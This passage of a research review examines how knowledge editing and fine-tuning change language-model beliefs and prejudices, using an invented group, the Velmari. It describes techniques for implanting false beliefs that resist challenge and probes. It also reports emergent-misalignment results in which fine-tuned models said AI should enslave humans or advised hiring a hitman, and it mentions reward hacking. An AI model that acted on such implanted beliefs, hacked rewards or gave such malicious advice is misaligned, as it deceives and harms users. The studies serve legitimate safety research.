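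### A benchmark built on logical rules

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) generated the test questions in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* automatically. They used a program to search for regularities in facts from DBpedia, a public database. One such rule is that a married person has the same nationality as their spouse. Under this rule, if an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, her husband's nationality should change too.

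Answers were scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the expected answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large produced the widest gap, scoring 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the facts they implied. With ROME on GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 16.4 and 8.7. Knowledge Neurons, a method that edits the individual neurons it links to a fact, scored higher on the implied facts (14.3) than on the edited ones (1.3).

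An edit that the model barely learned is unlikely to have worked ten times better on related facts than on the edited fact itself. More likely, the model could already answer some of the implied questions, one of which asks for Carl Sagan's occupation. The rules are also looser than the word "logical" suggests. Spouses can have different nationalities, so a model that still says Hobson's husband is British has not made a logical mistake.

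All the models in this benchmark are versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They did poorly even on the edited facts, so their failure on implied facts is weak evidence about current models.

### When a model can reason step by step

Most portability tests have the model finish a sentence, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is". The model must identify the father and his position before it writes the first word of the answer. Ye and colleagues argue that an edit can't be expected to make the model do this correctly, because many possible sets of weights fit the edited statement equally well but give different answers to the combined question. Which set the editing program reaches depends on other choices, including some that look like minor technical settings.

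MEMIT usually searches for a new value in large steps, with a learning rate of 0.5, which produces activations unlike the model's normal ones. When Ye and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01 and changed nothing else, MEMIT did better on every measure than a version that other researchers had designed to stop edits from affecting the wrong questions. Some of the published failures of edits to spread to related facts may therefore come from poor settings.

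Ye and colleagues then put the combined questions to edited models as ordinary chat messages, so that the models could write out their reasoning. A second model graded how well each answer fitted the new fact, and the researchers converted the grades to a 0–100 scale. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.4 before editing and 55.0 after an edit with ROME, an older method that had done badly in earlier tests. Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest model they tested, scored 65.8 after a ROME edit.

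Of the Qwen answers, 57% were graded fully right and 24% fully wrong. In 81% of the correct answers, the model stated the edited fact and then drew the conclusion from it. A newer model can thus make up for a narrow edit by recalling the new fact and reasoning from it.

A corrected fact can affect the model's answer to a related question only if the question leads the model to recall that fact. A question about who should compensate Harbour Bank's savers does this, but a request to choose between two tenants, one of them Velmari, gives the model no cue to recall the bank, so the correction may not influence the choice.

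### How the old answer comes back

An edited model can also return to its old answer to the question the edit targeted. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, give the example of a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president. It completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but with Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old answer when text like this question comes before it.

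The test used three prefixes: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer. All three methods succeeded on all the plain prompts.

| Method | After the Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
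| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These rates overstate how often a typical edit fails, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had shown the problem. Copying may also explain some of the effect, since every prefix contains the old answer and language models tend to reuse words that have just appeared. Putting a different wrong answer in the prefix would show how much of the effect depends on what the model used to believe.

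To find the mechanism, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the prompt with and without the prefix. They then copied activations from the run with the prefix into the run without it, one layer and one token at a time, and recorded how the answer changed. In the early layers, at the last token of the subject, the prefix made the new answer build up more slowly, although the old answer did not overtake it there. In the later layers, at the last token of the prompt, the old answer became more likely than the new one.

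They traced the later effect to a few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. These heads carried the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Switching them off in Llama 3 8B after a ROME edit lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36% and raised that of the new one from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore cause part of the problem, but the old answer was still more likely without them.

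Xie and colleagues also split each head's output matrix into directions and selected those that contributed most to the old answer. In four of the six heads they examined, these directions pointed to the old answer in roughly half to three quarters of cases, and to the new answer in fewer than a tenth. The researchers found similar heads in models trained to unlearn information. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the most influential tenth of the directions cut the probability of the supposedly forgotten answer from 54% to 29%.

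The old fact may have more than one route to the output. ROME and MEMIT change MLPs but not the later attention heads, so the right context can still bring out the old answer through those heads. People who have heard a rumour tend to supply that context by putting the old answer in their question, as in "Did a Velmari family bring down Harbour Bank?"

### Belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of how a changed fact affects a model internally. The researchers implanted 24 false claims rather than corrections and tested how far the models treated these claims like facts from their original training. They call this belief depth and judge it by three criteria.

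- The model uses the claim in tasks and inferences that are several steps removed from it.
- The claim survives challenges from others and the model's own scrutiny.
- The model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for facts it learned in the usual way.

The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were invented outcomes of recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most implausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed background account that treated it as true.

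They then compared three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to accept the claims. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions, and they kept the most effective. For model editing, they broke the account into single-sentence facts and inserted them with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

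Slocum and colleagues tested whether models applied implanted false claims to distantly related questions. For the claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually answered in line with the implanted claims, though less so for the most implausible ones. AlphaEdit largely failed. It often inserted one aspect of a claim without the rest, and adding more edits for each claim didn't reliably help.

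This comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, which is designed to edit single associations, not whole narratives. It also favors document training, because some of the documents may have covered consequences that later appeared in the tests.

The variety of the documents greatly affected how far the change spread. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the account. The model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on distant inferences. A developer who corrects a claim about the Velmari with thousands of rewordings could therefore get excellent results on direct questions but little spread to related facts.

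The researchers told the model that it had recently been trained on a false claim and should answer from first principles. In other tests, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted and edited models often abandoned the claim. Models trained on documents mostly kept their claims, except for some of the most implausible, and often argued back. Extra reasoning made little difference. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, at most 10% of the reasoning texts switched from one position to the other.

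*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests combining prompting with document training. The model trains on documents while the matching claim is in its instructions, so that it learns to adopt whatever claims later appear there. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still dropped the beliefs under repeated push-back, which did not happen with ordinary document training. Resistance to push-back is useful in a correction because some users will argue for the old claim.

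Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. After prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The most implausible claims were again the exception.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. Because the probes' training data now included implanted falsehoods, a probe could learn whatever set them apart. The probes detected most of the false claims. They missed only the most plausible ones implanted by document training, which were all of the invented events from after the model's original training data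 ended and three of the five from before. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the generated documents used many words for surprise and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

### Why implausible claims stay brittle

The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text containing it. Implausible claims also needed more varied training. For one such claim, the share of the model's answers to open questions that fitted the claim fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers trained it on 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000.

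The likelihood the original model assigned to a false claim, relative to the true alternative, accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most measures. Similarly, a notice in the training documents that they were false weakened the implausible claims but had little or no effect on the others.

This is probably because a model has learned many facts about orbits, tides and falling objects that conflict with an inverse cube law, and the new documents deal with only some of them. Solving a physics problem requires the formula, which the training changed, while a request to find errors leads the model to compare the formula with everything else it has learned. An invented event in Indonesian foreign policy conflicts with much less of what the model has learned.

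How easily a false belief about a group can be corrected may depend on how much of the training text supports it. The claim that a Velmari family ruined one bank may have few connections to other claims, so a modest set of documents might replace it. But if the original training text described the Velmari as dishonest thousands of times, in stories, jokes and news reports, a new document that calls them ordinary people is implausible given that text. The correction might then hold in direct answers but fail when a question draws on the older material.

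### Neighbouring beliefs

A small experiment published as a forum post tested more directly what happens to beliefs near an implanted one. It used two Llama 3 models (3 billion and 8 billion weights) trained on documents supporting three very implausible claims. A probe then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how true each model represented a set of statements to be. For each claim, the set included 20 statements that the claim should make more likely but not certain.

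The spread to related statements varied a lot between models and claims. After training on false baking instructions, the estimate for the claim itself rose by 0.53 in the smaller model, and the estimates for related statements rose by 0.27 on average, a transfer ratio of about 0.5. In the larger model, the estimate for the claim rose by 0.38, but the estimates for related statements did not rise. When the claim was that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are, the larger model's estimates rose by 0.54 for the claim and 0.16 for related statements.

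The smaller model also changed its estimates for unrelated statements, so its wider spread was partly a lack of precision. Training on false claims also brought estimates for plain truths and plain falsehoods closer together. In the larger model, the gap between the average estimates shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. But training on mathematics problems shrank it to 0.75, so the falsehood of the claims may not be the cause. The experiment used two small models and 20 statements per category, so it is only tentative evidence that spread can differ sharply from claim to claim.

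### Implied facts and other signs of a prejudice

In most of these tests, the new fact determines what the related answers should be, but correcting one prejudiced belief doesn't determine whether the others are true. If bad loans ruined Harbour Bank, then the Velmari family did not, but this doesn't show whether Velmari clinics forge vaccination records. A model could score perfectly on portability, correct everything it says about the bank, and keep its nineteen other hostile beliefs.

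The standard measures would reward that outcome. The claim about the clinics doesn't depend on what happened to the bank, so it could reasonably appear in a locality test, where any change counts as damage. A correction that made the model less hostile in general, and so stopped it from making the claim about the clinics, would score lower.

Poor spread to related facts doesn't rule out a change in orientation either. A model may fail to work out who regulates property lending because it is bad at combining facts. The edit could still change how the model describes Velmari people in general, without any inference, by altering weights that those descriptions also depend on.

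*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) comes closer to testing the difference between what a model says and how it behaves more widely. It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the task instead of doing it properly. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this spread by training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable.

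After the document training, the models described reward hacking more favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned when they later learned to do it. An instruction during that later training that presented reward hacking as acceptable prevented this. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training steers later behaviour predictably when it adds a new association, but is less reliable when it has to override an existing one. Correcting a prejudice means overriding an existing association, so documents about honest Velmari clinics and careful Velmari tenants might change what a model says about the Velmari while its older association of the group with dishonesty still shapes what it learns next.

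## How training on narrow data can produce a broad orientation

If a model's false claims about a group share a source, training on a few of them might change that source. Responses the training never covered would then move in the same direction. The most careful experiment of this kind concerns beliefs about the self. The experiments on groups are older or use cruder measures, so part of the case for groups rests on analogy.

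### Six beliefs about the self

Wu and colleagues took their predictions from psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's model, a core belief such as "I am incapable" is the common source of a person's immediate thoughts, rules for living, ways of coping, memories and explanations of events. If language models have absorbed a similar structure from human writing, training them on the immediate thoughts alone should change the rest.

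The researchers combined 173 everyday situations with questions such as "What went through your mind?" to make 343 prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered each prompt once from each of six beliefs about the self (that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each) and once neutrally. An automatic screen discarded replies that named a belief or explained the speaker's own thinking. The six training sets therefore share their prompts and differ only in the belief behind the replies. They trained one adapter per belief in each of ten models, which had between 1.7 billion and 70 billion weights.

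Their test, which clinicians wrote, has 96 situations, each with a question and six possible replies, one for each belief. The models didn't write anything. Instead, the researchers gave every reply a score:

score = (1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply, and each p is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the situation, the question and the tokens before it. Dividing by n keeps short replies from scoring higher just because they are short. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

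Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training on that belief, they chose it 31% to 41% of the time on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The table breaks this down by what the question asks for.

| What the question asks for | Average rise over ten models, in points | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate thought (trained) | 22 | 15–28 |
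| A description of oneself | 25 | 19–32 |
| A rule for living | 25 | 19–31 |
| An explanation of an event | 19 | 10–24 |
| What one notices or remembers | 16 | 8–21 |
| What one does | 14 | 8–22 |

Models' descriptions of themselves changed almost twice as much as their choices about what to do. If the same holds for their attitudes toward groups, a tester who asks a model only for its opinion of the Velmari will overestimate how much its treatment of Velmari tenants has changed.

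### Simpler explanations

To control for the effects of fine-tuning itself, the researchers also trained adapters on the neutral replies for three of the models. For every belief and every training run, the adapter trained on the belief chose it more often than the matching neutral adapter did.

Copying doesn't explain the result either. None of the 576 replies in the test appeared word for word in the training data, and only 1.7% shared five consecutive words with it. In the six models Wu and colleagues checked, removing the test items most similar to the training data changed the estimates by at most 2.2 points.

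A model might also have worked out the belief from a few sentences that nearly stated it. To test this, the researchers had two language models rate how easily a reader could infer the belief from each training sentence, then trained adapters on only the half rated harder. The rise on untrained questions was 17.4 points, compared with 21.7 for the easier half. The rise on trained questions was also smaller, so the ratio between the two rises hardly changed. The harder sentences still contained some hints. Even so, a developer who filters out openly hostile claims about the Velmari may miss many sentences that transmit the same attitude less visibly.

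Mood is harder to separate from belief. The trained belief made up 46% to 52% of a model's choices within its own group, negative or positive, where an even split would give each belief 33%. The exception was "unlovable", where training raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. Clinicians who sorted the replies without seeing the key also confused these two more than any other negative pair.

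The researchers then tried to predict the pattern of changes in one model from the other nine. Whether each reply was positive or negative alone explained 30% of the variation. Adding whether it matched the trained belief raised this to 40%, and adding whether it expressed the opposite belief raised it to 42%. So a general gloomy or cheerful tone accounts for much of what can be predicted, and the particular belief accounts for some of the rest. Training on hostile claims about the Velmari would probably also produce both general negativity and changes specific to the Velmari.

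### Whose reactions the model learns

The same sentences had different effects depending on how the researchers presented them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rise on untrained questions was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a person named Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same in two other models.

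A developer's correction might therefore spread less if it is a document reporting that somebody judged a Velmari tenant fairly than if it is a set of examples in which the model itself makes the fair judgement. This is an inference, because Wu and colleagues installed beliefs and did not correct any. The presentations also differed in format, so the gap may not come only from who was speaking.

The researchers also rewrote the test to ask how Sam would react and how Jordan, who never appears in the training data, would react. Answers about Sam, Jordan and the model itself shifted by similar amounts, within 2.4 points of each other. Training on Sam's thoughts shifted answers about Sam more, but only by 2 to 4 points. Training a model to react as an incapable person also made it predict incapable reactions from people it was not trained on.

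This is evidence that attitudes towards a group would spread broadly rather than precisely. Beliefs about one person changed judgements of people in general, so a model trained on hostile reactions to the Velmari might become harsher towards everyone.

### A direction shared by many responses

If different responses share a source, some sign of it should appear in the model's activations. For each belief, Wu and colleagues recorded activations just before the model would reply to the 12 test items about immediate thoughts, both with and without the adapter. They averaged the differences to get a direction in activation space along which the trained and untrained models differ.

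They then added this direction to the untrained model's activations throughout the test, trying nine combinations of layer and strength in each of three models. In seven of the nine combinations in Llama 3.1 8B, and five of the nine in each of the other two models, the untrained model shifted towards the right belief on the kinds of question they had not used to find the direction. The largest shifts were 30% to 60% as big as those from training.

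Removing part of an adapter is a better analogy for correction. The researchers split the weight changes in each adapter into a part common to all six beliefs, a part for positive or negative tone, and a part specific to one belief. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the specific part lowered the trained belief's share of same-tone choices from 51.1% to 44.8%, still well above the 33% expected from tone alone. Removing the part specific to a different belief of the same tone left the share at 49.9%. A common source probably exists in these models, but it isn't a single component, or at least not one this method can isolate.

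### Persistence, and how much of it is belief

During training, the instructions described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers removed these instructions or replaced them with "You are a helpful assistant", between 44% and 88% of the shift remained.

The shift also affected other tasks. Models trained on the belief that they are worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on the belief that they are worthy, by 12.5 to 15.3 points in four of five sets of adapters and by 6.9 in the fifth. Models trained on the belief that they are incapable abstained more often on factual questions, as the first section described, although "I don't know" appeared in only four of their 343 training replies. The belief that they are unlovable had no clear effect of its own on behaviour.

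One check weakens the case for calling this a "belief". The researchers measured how strongly each model favoured each test reply when the prompt was just "Say something", then subtracted that preference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rise on untrained questions fell from about 22 points to 6.1, and the trained belief's share of same-tone choices fell to 36%, close to chance. Most of the effect was therefore a preference for certain sentences regardless of context. This doesn't rule out an orientation, which is also a tendency that holds across situations. But a habit of speech would produce the same result, and the main evidence against that explanation comes from the tests on other tasks.

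Wu and colleagues did not test long conversations or how the models respond to contrary evidence. Their models also had no dominant belief about the self before training. No belief was the most popular choice on more than three of the five kinds of question left out of training. By contrast, a prejudice from a model's original training text would already be in the model, and Jose and Stastny's results suggest that overriding an old association is less reliable than adding a new one.

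### Partisan text and hostility towards "them"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study of hostility between groups. The researchers had models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and used a classifier to label each completion positive, neutral or negative. They counted it as hostility towards the outgroup (a group the speaker doesn't belong to) if "They are" sentences were negative more often than "We are" sentences.

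Researchers fine-tuned models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on Twitter posts by American Republicans or Democrats. The odds of a negative completion were 1.8 times as high for "They are" as for "We are" before this training, and 6.5 times as high afterwards. The odds of a positive completion were higher for "We are", and that ratio rose from 1.9 to 4.6. One small GPT-2 model trained on Republican posts completed one sentence as "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

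All sentences became less positive, including those about the ingroup, so part of the change was general negativity. But negative completions increased especially for "They are", so fine-tuning had also changed how the model described outsiders relative to insiders.

To find which sentences in the training data were responsible, Hu and colleagues then retrained the smallest GPT-2 model after removing half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both.

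- Removing half of either kind lowered both biases slightly.
- Removing all of either kind lowered them further.
- Removing all of both kinds brought the biases to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, and almost eliminated the extra positivity towards "us".

So praise for the ingroup contributed to the bias, and a filter for hostile statements would not have removed that praise. Removing every sentence classified as negative about "them" didn't fully prevent completions about "them" from becoming slightly more negative. The filter may have missed some of the cause because it looked only at sentences containing words like "we" or "they", so an attack on "the Democrats" without such a word would have stayed in the data.

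These runs show which data produce the hostility, but not whether a later correction can remove it, because the researchers took the sentences out before training. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. The outgroup was usually an unnamed "they". Because the classifier measured sentiment, it would count "They are starving" as negative even though the sentence could express sympathy.

The same study includes some evidence that broad training can reduce hostility. In three model families, models trained to follow instructions showed less hostility towards the outgroup than comparable models without that training, although their preference for the ingroup was not significantly lower. Instruction training covers thousands of tasks, so this is weak evidence of what a few corrections can do.

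### One biased sentence

A much smaller intervention can affect answers about other groups. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) inserted single stereotyped statements into Llama 3 8B and measured bias in its answers about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. They made five separate edits for each category and averaged the results. When they used ROME to insert one sentence about gender, the bias score rose for gender and most of the other categories, including race and religion. Fine-tuning on one sentence had similar effects, while putting the sentence in the prompt had a much smaller effect. Scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so the edits had not simply broken the model.

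This result could mean that teaching a model one stereotype about women makes it more prejudiced about race, but the edits may only have taught it to name a group instead of answering "unknown". The test questions describe two people without saying, for instance, which of them is the better candidate, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Chen and colleagues counted every other answer as biased, including answers that go against the stereotype. They also describe these edits as replacing the answer "unknown" with one that names a group.

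The edit may therefore have taught the model to stop answering "unknown", which would raise bias scores in every category without any new hostility. A better test would count stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers separately. Both should rise if the model had started guessing, but stereotyped answers should rise more if it had become more prejudiced.

The results also varied greatly with the sentence. Over five edits using different sentences about gender, the race score had a standard deviation of 21.8 points, so the average effect of a single sentence is uncertain. A correction might have a similar side effect in reverse. Training the model to say "unknown" about Velmari tenants might improve bias scores for other groups because the model has become more willing to abstain.

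Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to moral judgement in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. They changed what a model would do in one moral scenario, or how it judged one action, and then tested it on other scenarios. Their benchmark contains 1,001 scenarios from ten sets, ranging from everyday manners to dilemmas without a clear answer. A single edit could shift a model's accuracy across many of them. Judgements about justice and virtue were the most sensitive, while those about duties were more stable.

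Unlike most work on harmful edits, this study also changed the weights to improve behaviour, which is closer to a correction, and those edits were effective too. However, Huang and colleagues require a successful edit to leave the model's behaviour on all other inputs unchanged. By that standard, the wider shift is a side effect even when it is an improvement.

Accuracy is also an ambiguous measure. The researchers balanced the right answers, so a model making yes-or-no judgements at random would score about 50%. A fall from 80% to 50% could mean the edit had damaged the model's ability to judge, while a fall to 20% would mean it had reversed the judgements. Neither result would show how the model treats a particular group.

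### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of broad change from narrow data comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that GPT-4o began to act deceptively and give malicious advice after training on code with security flaws. A model is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers and users want. The team called this misalignment "emergent" because AI researchers use that word for unexpected behaviours that appear only once a language model is large or capable enough.

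Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning or comment. After training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of replies to new coding requests. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used a separate GPT-4o model to rate how harmful and how coherent the answers were. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some said that AI should enslave humans, some praised Nazi ideology, and one suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman.

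Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Secure code. The researchers trained a model on sound code in the same way, to check whether training on code was enough.
- Compliance. They trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests, to check whether the first model had merely lost its safeguards.
- Requested flaws. They used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

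None of these controls produced similar misalignment. The last is the most informative because it changed only the reason for writing the code. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent behind the replies. Writing flawed code for a user who wants a working program suggests an assistant that harms people, while writing the same code for a teacher suggests a helpful one.

If they are right, why a model makes a hostile statement during training matters, as well as what it says. A reply that insults the Velmari should have a different effect from one that quotes the insult for a history lesson. Wu and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect when they presented sentences as worksheet examples, which cut the spread roughly in half.

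The training data does not have to be code. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the model on 14,927 of these sequences, leaving out the instruction to be evil. That model also gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data. Models trained on ordinary number sequences gave almost no misaligned answers. OpenAI trained a model to give incorrect advice on car maintenance, and the model then gave a misaligned response when asked for ways to make money quickly.

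The strength of the model matters too. Betley and colleagues saw almost no effect in weaker models, but about 20% misaligned answers in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. If training on hostile claims about groups follows the same pattern, the experiments with GPT-2 may underestimate how far hostility would spread in a current model.

The effect also appeared in a base model, one trained only to predict text, so it doesn't require the later training that teaches a model to be a safe assistant. The exact rate is uncertain because the base model answered every question with code, and the researchers had to decide which harmful lines counted as insecure code and which as misalignment.

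A model trained only to write bad code can become harmful in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the research, Evans (2025) suggests that this happens because training rewards malicious behaviour in one area and applies no pressure to stay aligned elsewhere. This explains why nothing stops the harmful behaviour from spreading, but not why it spreads at all, since a change confined to code would satisfy the training equally well.

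One possible reason is that the model already has internal features that contribute to many kinds of harmful behaviour. Strengthening one of them would lower the loss on insecure code and also change answers to questions about husbands and world government. Betley and colleagues cite several studies in support, including one that found that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature. In this account, training on narrow data mostly selects a character the model had already learned from human writing.

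### A harmful character or hostility towards a group

This account suggests a rival explanation for broad hostility towards a group. Training on hostile claims about the Velmari might teach the model to play a hateful person, and hatred of the Velmari would be only one of that person's traits. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model trained on hostile claims about Velmari tenants.

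| What the training installed | Other claims about the Velmari | Claims about other groups | Harmful advice unrelated to groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility towards the Velmari | More hostile | Little change | Little change |
| Hostility towards outsiders in general | More hostile | More hostile | Little change |
| A harmful character | More hostile | More hostile | More common |

All three explanations predict new hostile claims about the Velmari, so testing for those claims can't distinguish between the explanations. For the same reason, finding that a correction makes the model less hostile can't distinguish between them either.

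Emergent misalignment fits the last row. The insecure code had nothing to do with social groups, yet some answers praised an ideology built on hatred of particular groups. Only one of the eight main test questions, the one on gender roles, was about a group topic, so the overall rate of 20% is a very weak measure of group hostility.

Training a model on beliefs about the self can change many of its responses in a consistent way without making it malicious. Wu and colleagues put the same eight questions to models trained on those beliefs and found misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. The models trained on beliefs about the self also continued to refuse harmful requests. However, a hostile claim about the Velmari harms people, so in that respect it is more like the bad advice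 than like feeling worthless after missing a bus, which harms nobody.

Partisan fine-tuning falls somewhere between these cases. Hostility increased more towards "they" than towards "we", so general malice alone can't explain the result. However, Hu and colleagues did not ask their fine-tuned models about several named groups or test them for other harmful behaviour, so their data can't distinguish hostility towards political opponents from hostility towards outsiders in general.

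The Systemic Misalignment project compared groups more directly. AE Studio, a company that sells AI alignment services, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and asked it more than 10,000 neutral, open-ended questions about the futures it preferred for various groups of people. Some of the answers were extremely hostile. AE Studio published the project as a website without a research paper, and it has a commercial interest in showing that current safety training is shallow. The results are best treated as preliminary until other researchers check them.

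Suppose a careful replication found that such a model was far more hostile to one group than to another. The insecure code could not have taught it that difference, because the code mentions neither group. The original training text may have contained more hatred of one group, which the harmful character then reproduced. Or earlier safety training may have suppressed hostility towards the two groups to different degrees, and fine-tuning on the code removed more of that suppression for one group. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need answers to the same questions from the original model, a model trained on secure code, and ideally the base model.

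If the first explanation is right, the two readings are partly compatible. A model could have a specific prejudice against the Velmari that stays hidden while the model acts as a helpful assistant and appears when training changes its character. Later training can make the character less harmful, at least on the usual test questions, but this might hide the prejudice again without removing it. Correcting individual claims about the Velmari might leave both the character and the prejudice in place.

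In the missing experiment, researchers would train one model on hostile claims about an invented people, a second on equally hostile claims about another, and a third on harmful advice that mentions no group. They would then test all three on held-out claims about both peoples, claims about real groups, and requests unrelated to groups. If the first two models each became hostile mainly to their own target, the training would have installed something specific to a group. If all three became similarly hostile to everyone, correcting claims about one people would address only one effect of the model's general character.

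## What stereotype editing and unlearning change beyond the trained claims

Several teams have trained language models to drop stereotypes and then tested them on material the training did not cover. The models had learned these stereotypes from their original training text, so these experiments bear on prejudice more directly than experiments with facts or beliefs about the self. But most of these experiments rely on one kind of score, and a model can score perfectly on it and still be quite prejudiced.

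### What a score of 50% means

The usual test is StereoSet or a benchmark modelled on it. StereoSet's items cover gender, profession, race and religion. An example in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) begins "My neighbor is Hispanic." Three sentences can follow: a stereotype ("He doesn't speak English."), a sentence that goes against it ("He went to college and is a teacher.") and an unrelated one ("Dogs have funny tails."). The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each sentence, without having it write anything, then calculates three numbers over all the items.

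- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items in which the stereotype is more probable than its opposite. The target is 50.
- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage in which the more probable of those two sentences beats the unrelated one. The target is 100.
- ICAT combines them as LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50. The target is again 100.

A model with an SS of 65 and an LMS of 90 has an ICAT of 63. If a correction brings the SS down to 60 but also lowers the LMS to 75, ICAT drops to 60, even though the model now favours stereotypes less often.

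An SS of 50 means only that the model prefers the stereotypical sentence in half the comparisons. A model that ranked sentences at random would also score 50. A model that strongly favoured the hostile sentence in ten items about Velmari crime and the flattering sentence in ten items about Velmari cooking would get the same score, and it could still accuse a Velmari tenant of theft.

Real models can also have a preference that their overall score doesn't show. Makovska and colleagues had annotators rate how serious the consequences would be if many people believed each stereotype in their benchmark. On stereotypes about veterans, MamayLM 27B, a Ukrainian adaptation of Google's Gemma 3, showed no clear overall preference, favouring the stereotype 56% of the time in Ukrainian and 55% in English. On the claims rated highly severe, the figures were 61% and 63%, both reliably above 50%.

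Sentence length can also decide the result. In this benchmark, the counter-stereotype is longer than the stereotype in 84% of the sets of three, because saying that something depends on the person takes more words. Every extra word lowers a sentence's total probability. When Makovska and colleagues compared total probabilities, the stereotype scored higher in 78% to 94% of cases across their six models. When they averaged over tokens instead, the range was 15% to 63%.

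Their solution was to compare each sentence with a copy that replaces the group with "people":

δ(x) = log p(x) − log p(x with "people")

The stereotype counts as preferred if its δ is higher than the counter-stereotype's. Suppose "Veterans do not respect the law" has a log probability of −30 and the same sentence about people has −29, so δ is −1. The longer counter-stereotype has −50 and its version about people has −52, so δ is +2. The stereotype is far more probable overall, but naming veterans made it less likely and the counter-stereotype more likely. δ measures prejudice better than the original StereoSet score because it compares the group with people in general.

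### Paraphrases of an edited sentence

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, tested seven editing methods on Meta's older LLaMA 2 7B model. They used only StereoSet pairs in which the model favoured the more biased sentence, and each edit was meant to raise the probability of the less biased one. They used a GPT-3.5 model to write three paraphrases of each sentence.

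The table covers three of the methods, each tested after a single edit. SERAC is the only one of the three that stores its edits in an external memory instead of changing the model's weights.

| Method | The edited sentence beats the biased one | The edited sentence beats every paraphrase of the biased one | Every paraphrase of the edited sentence beats every paraphrase of the biased one |
|---|---|---|---|
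| ROME | 96% | 95% | 5% |
| MEMIT | 94% | 88% | 3% |
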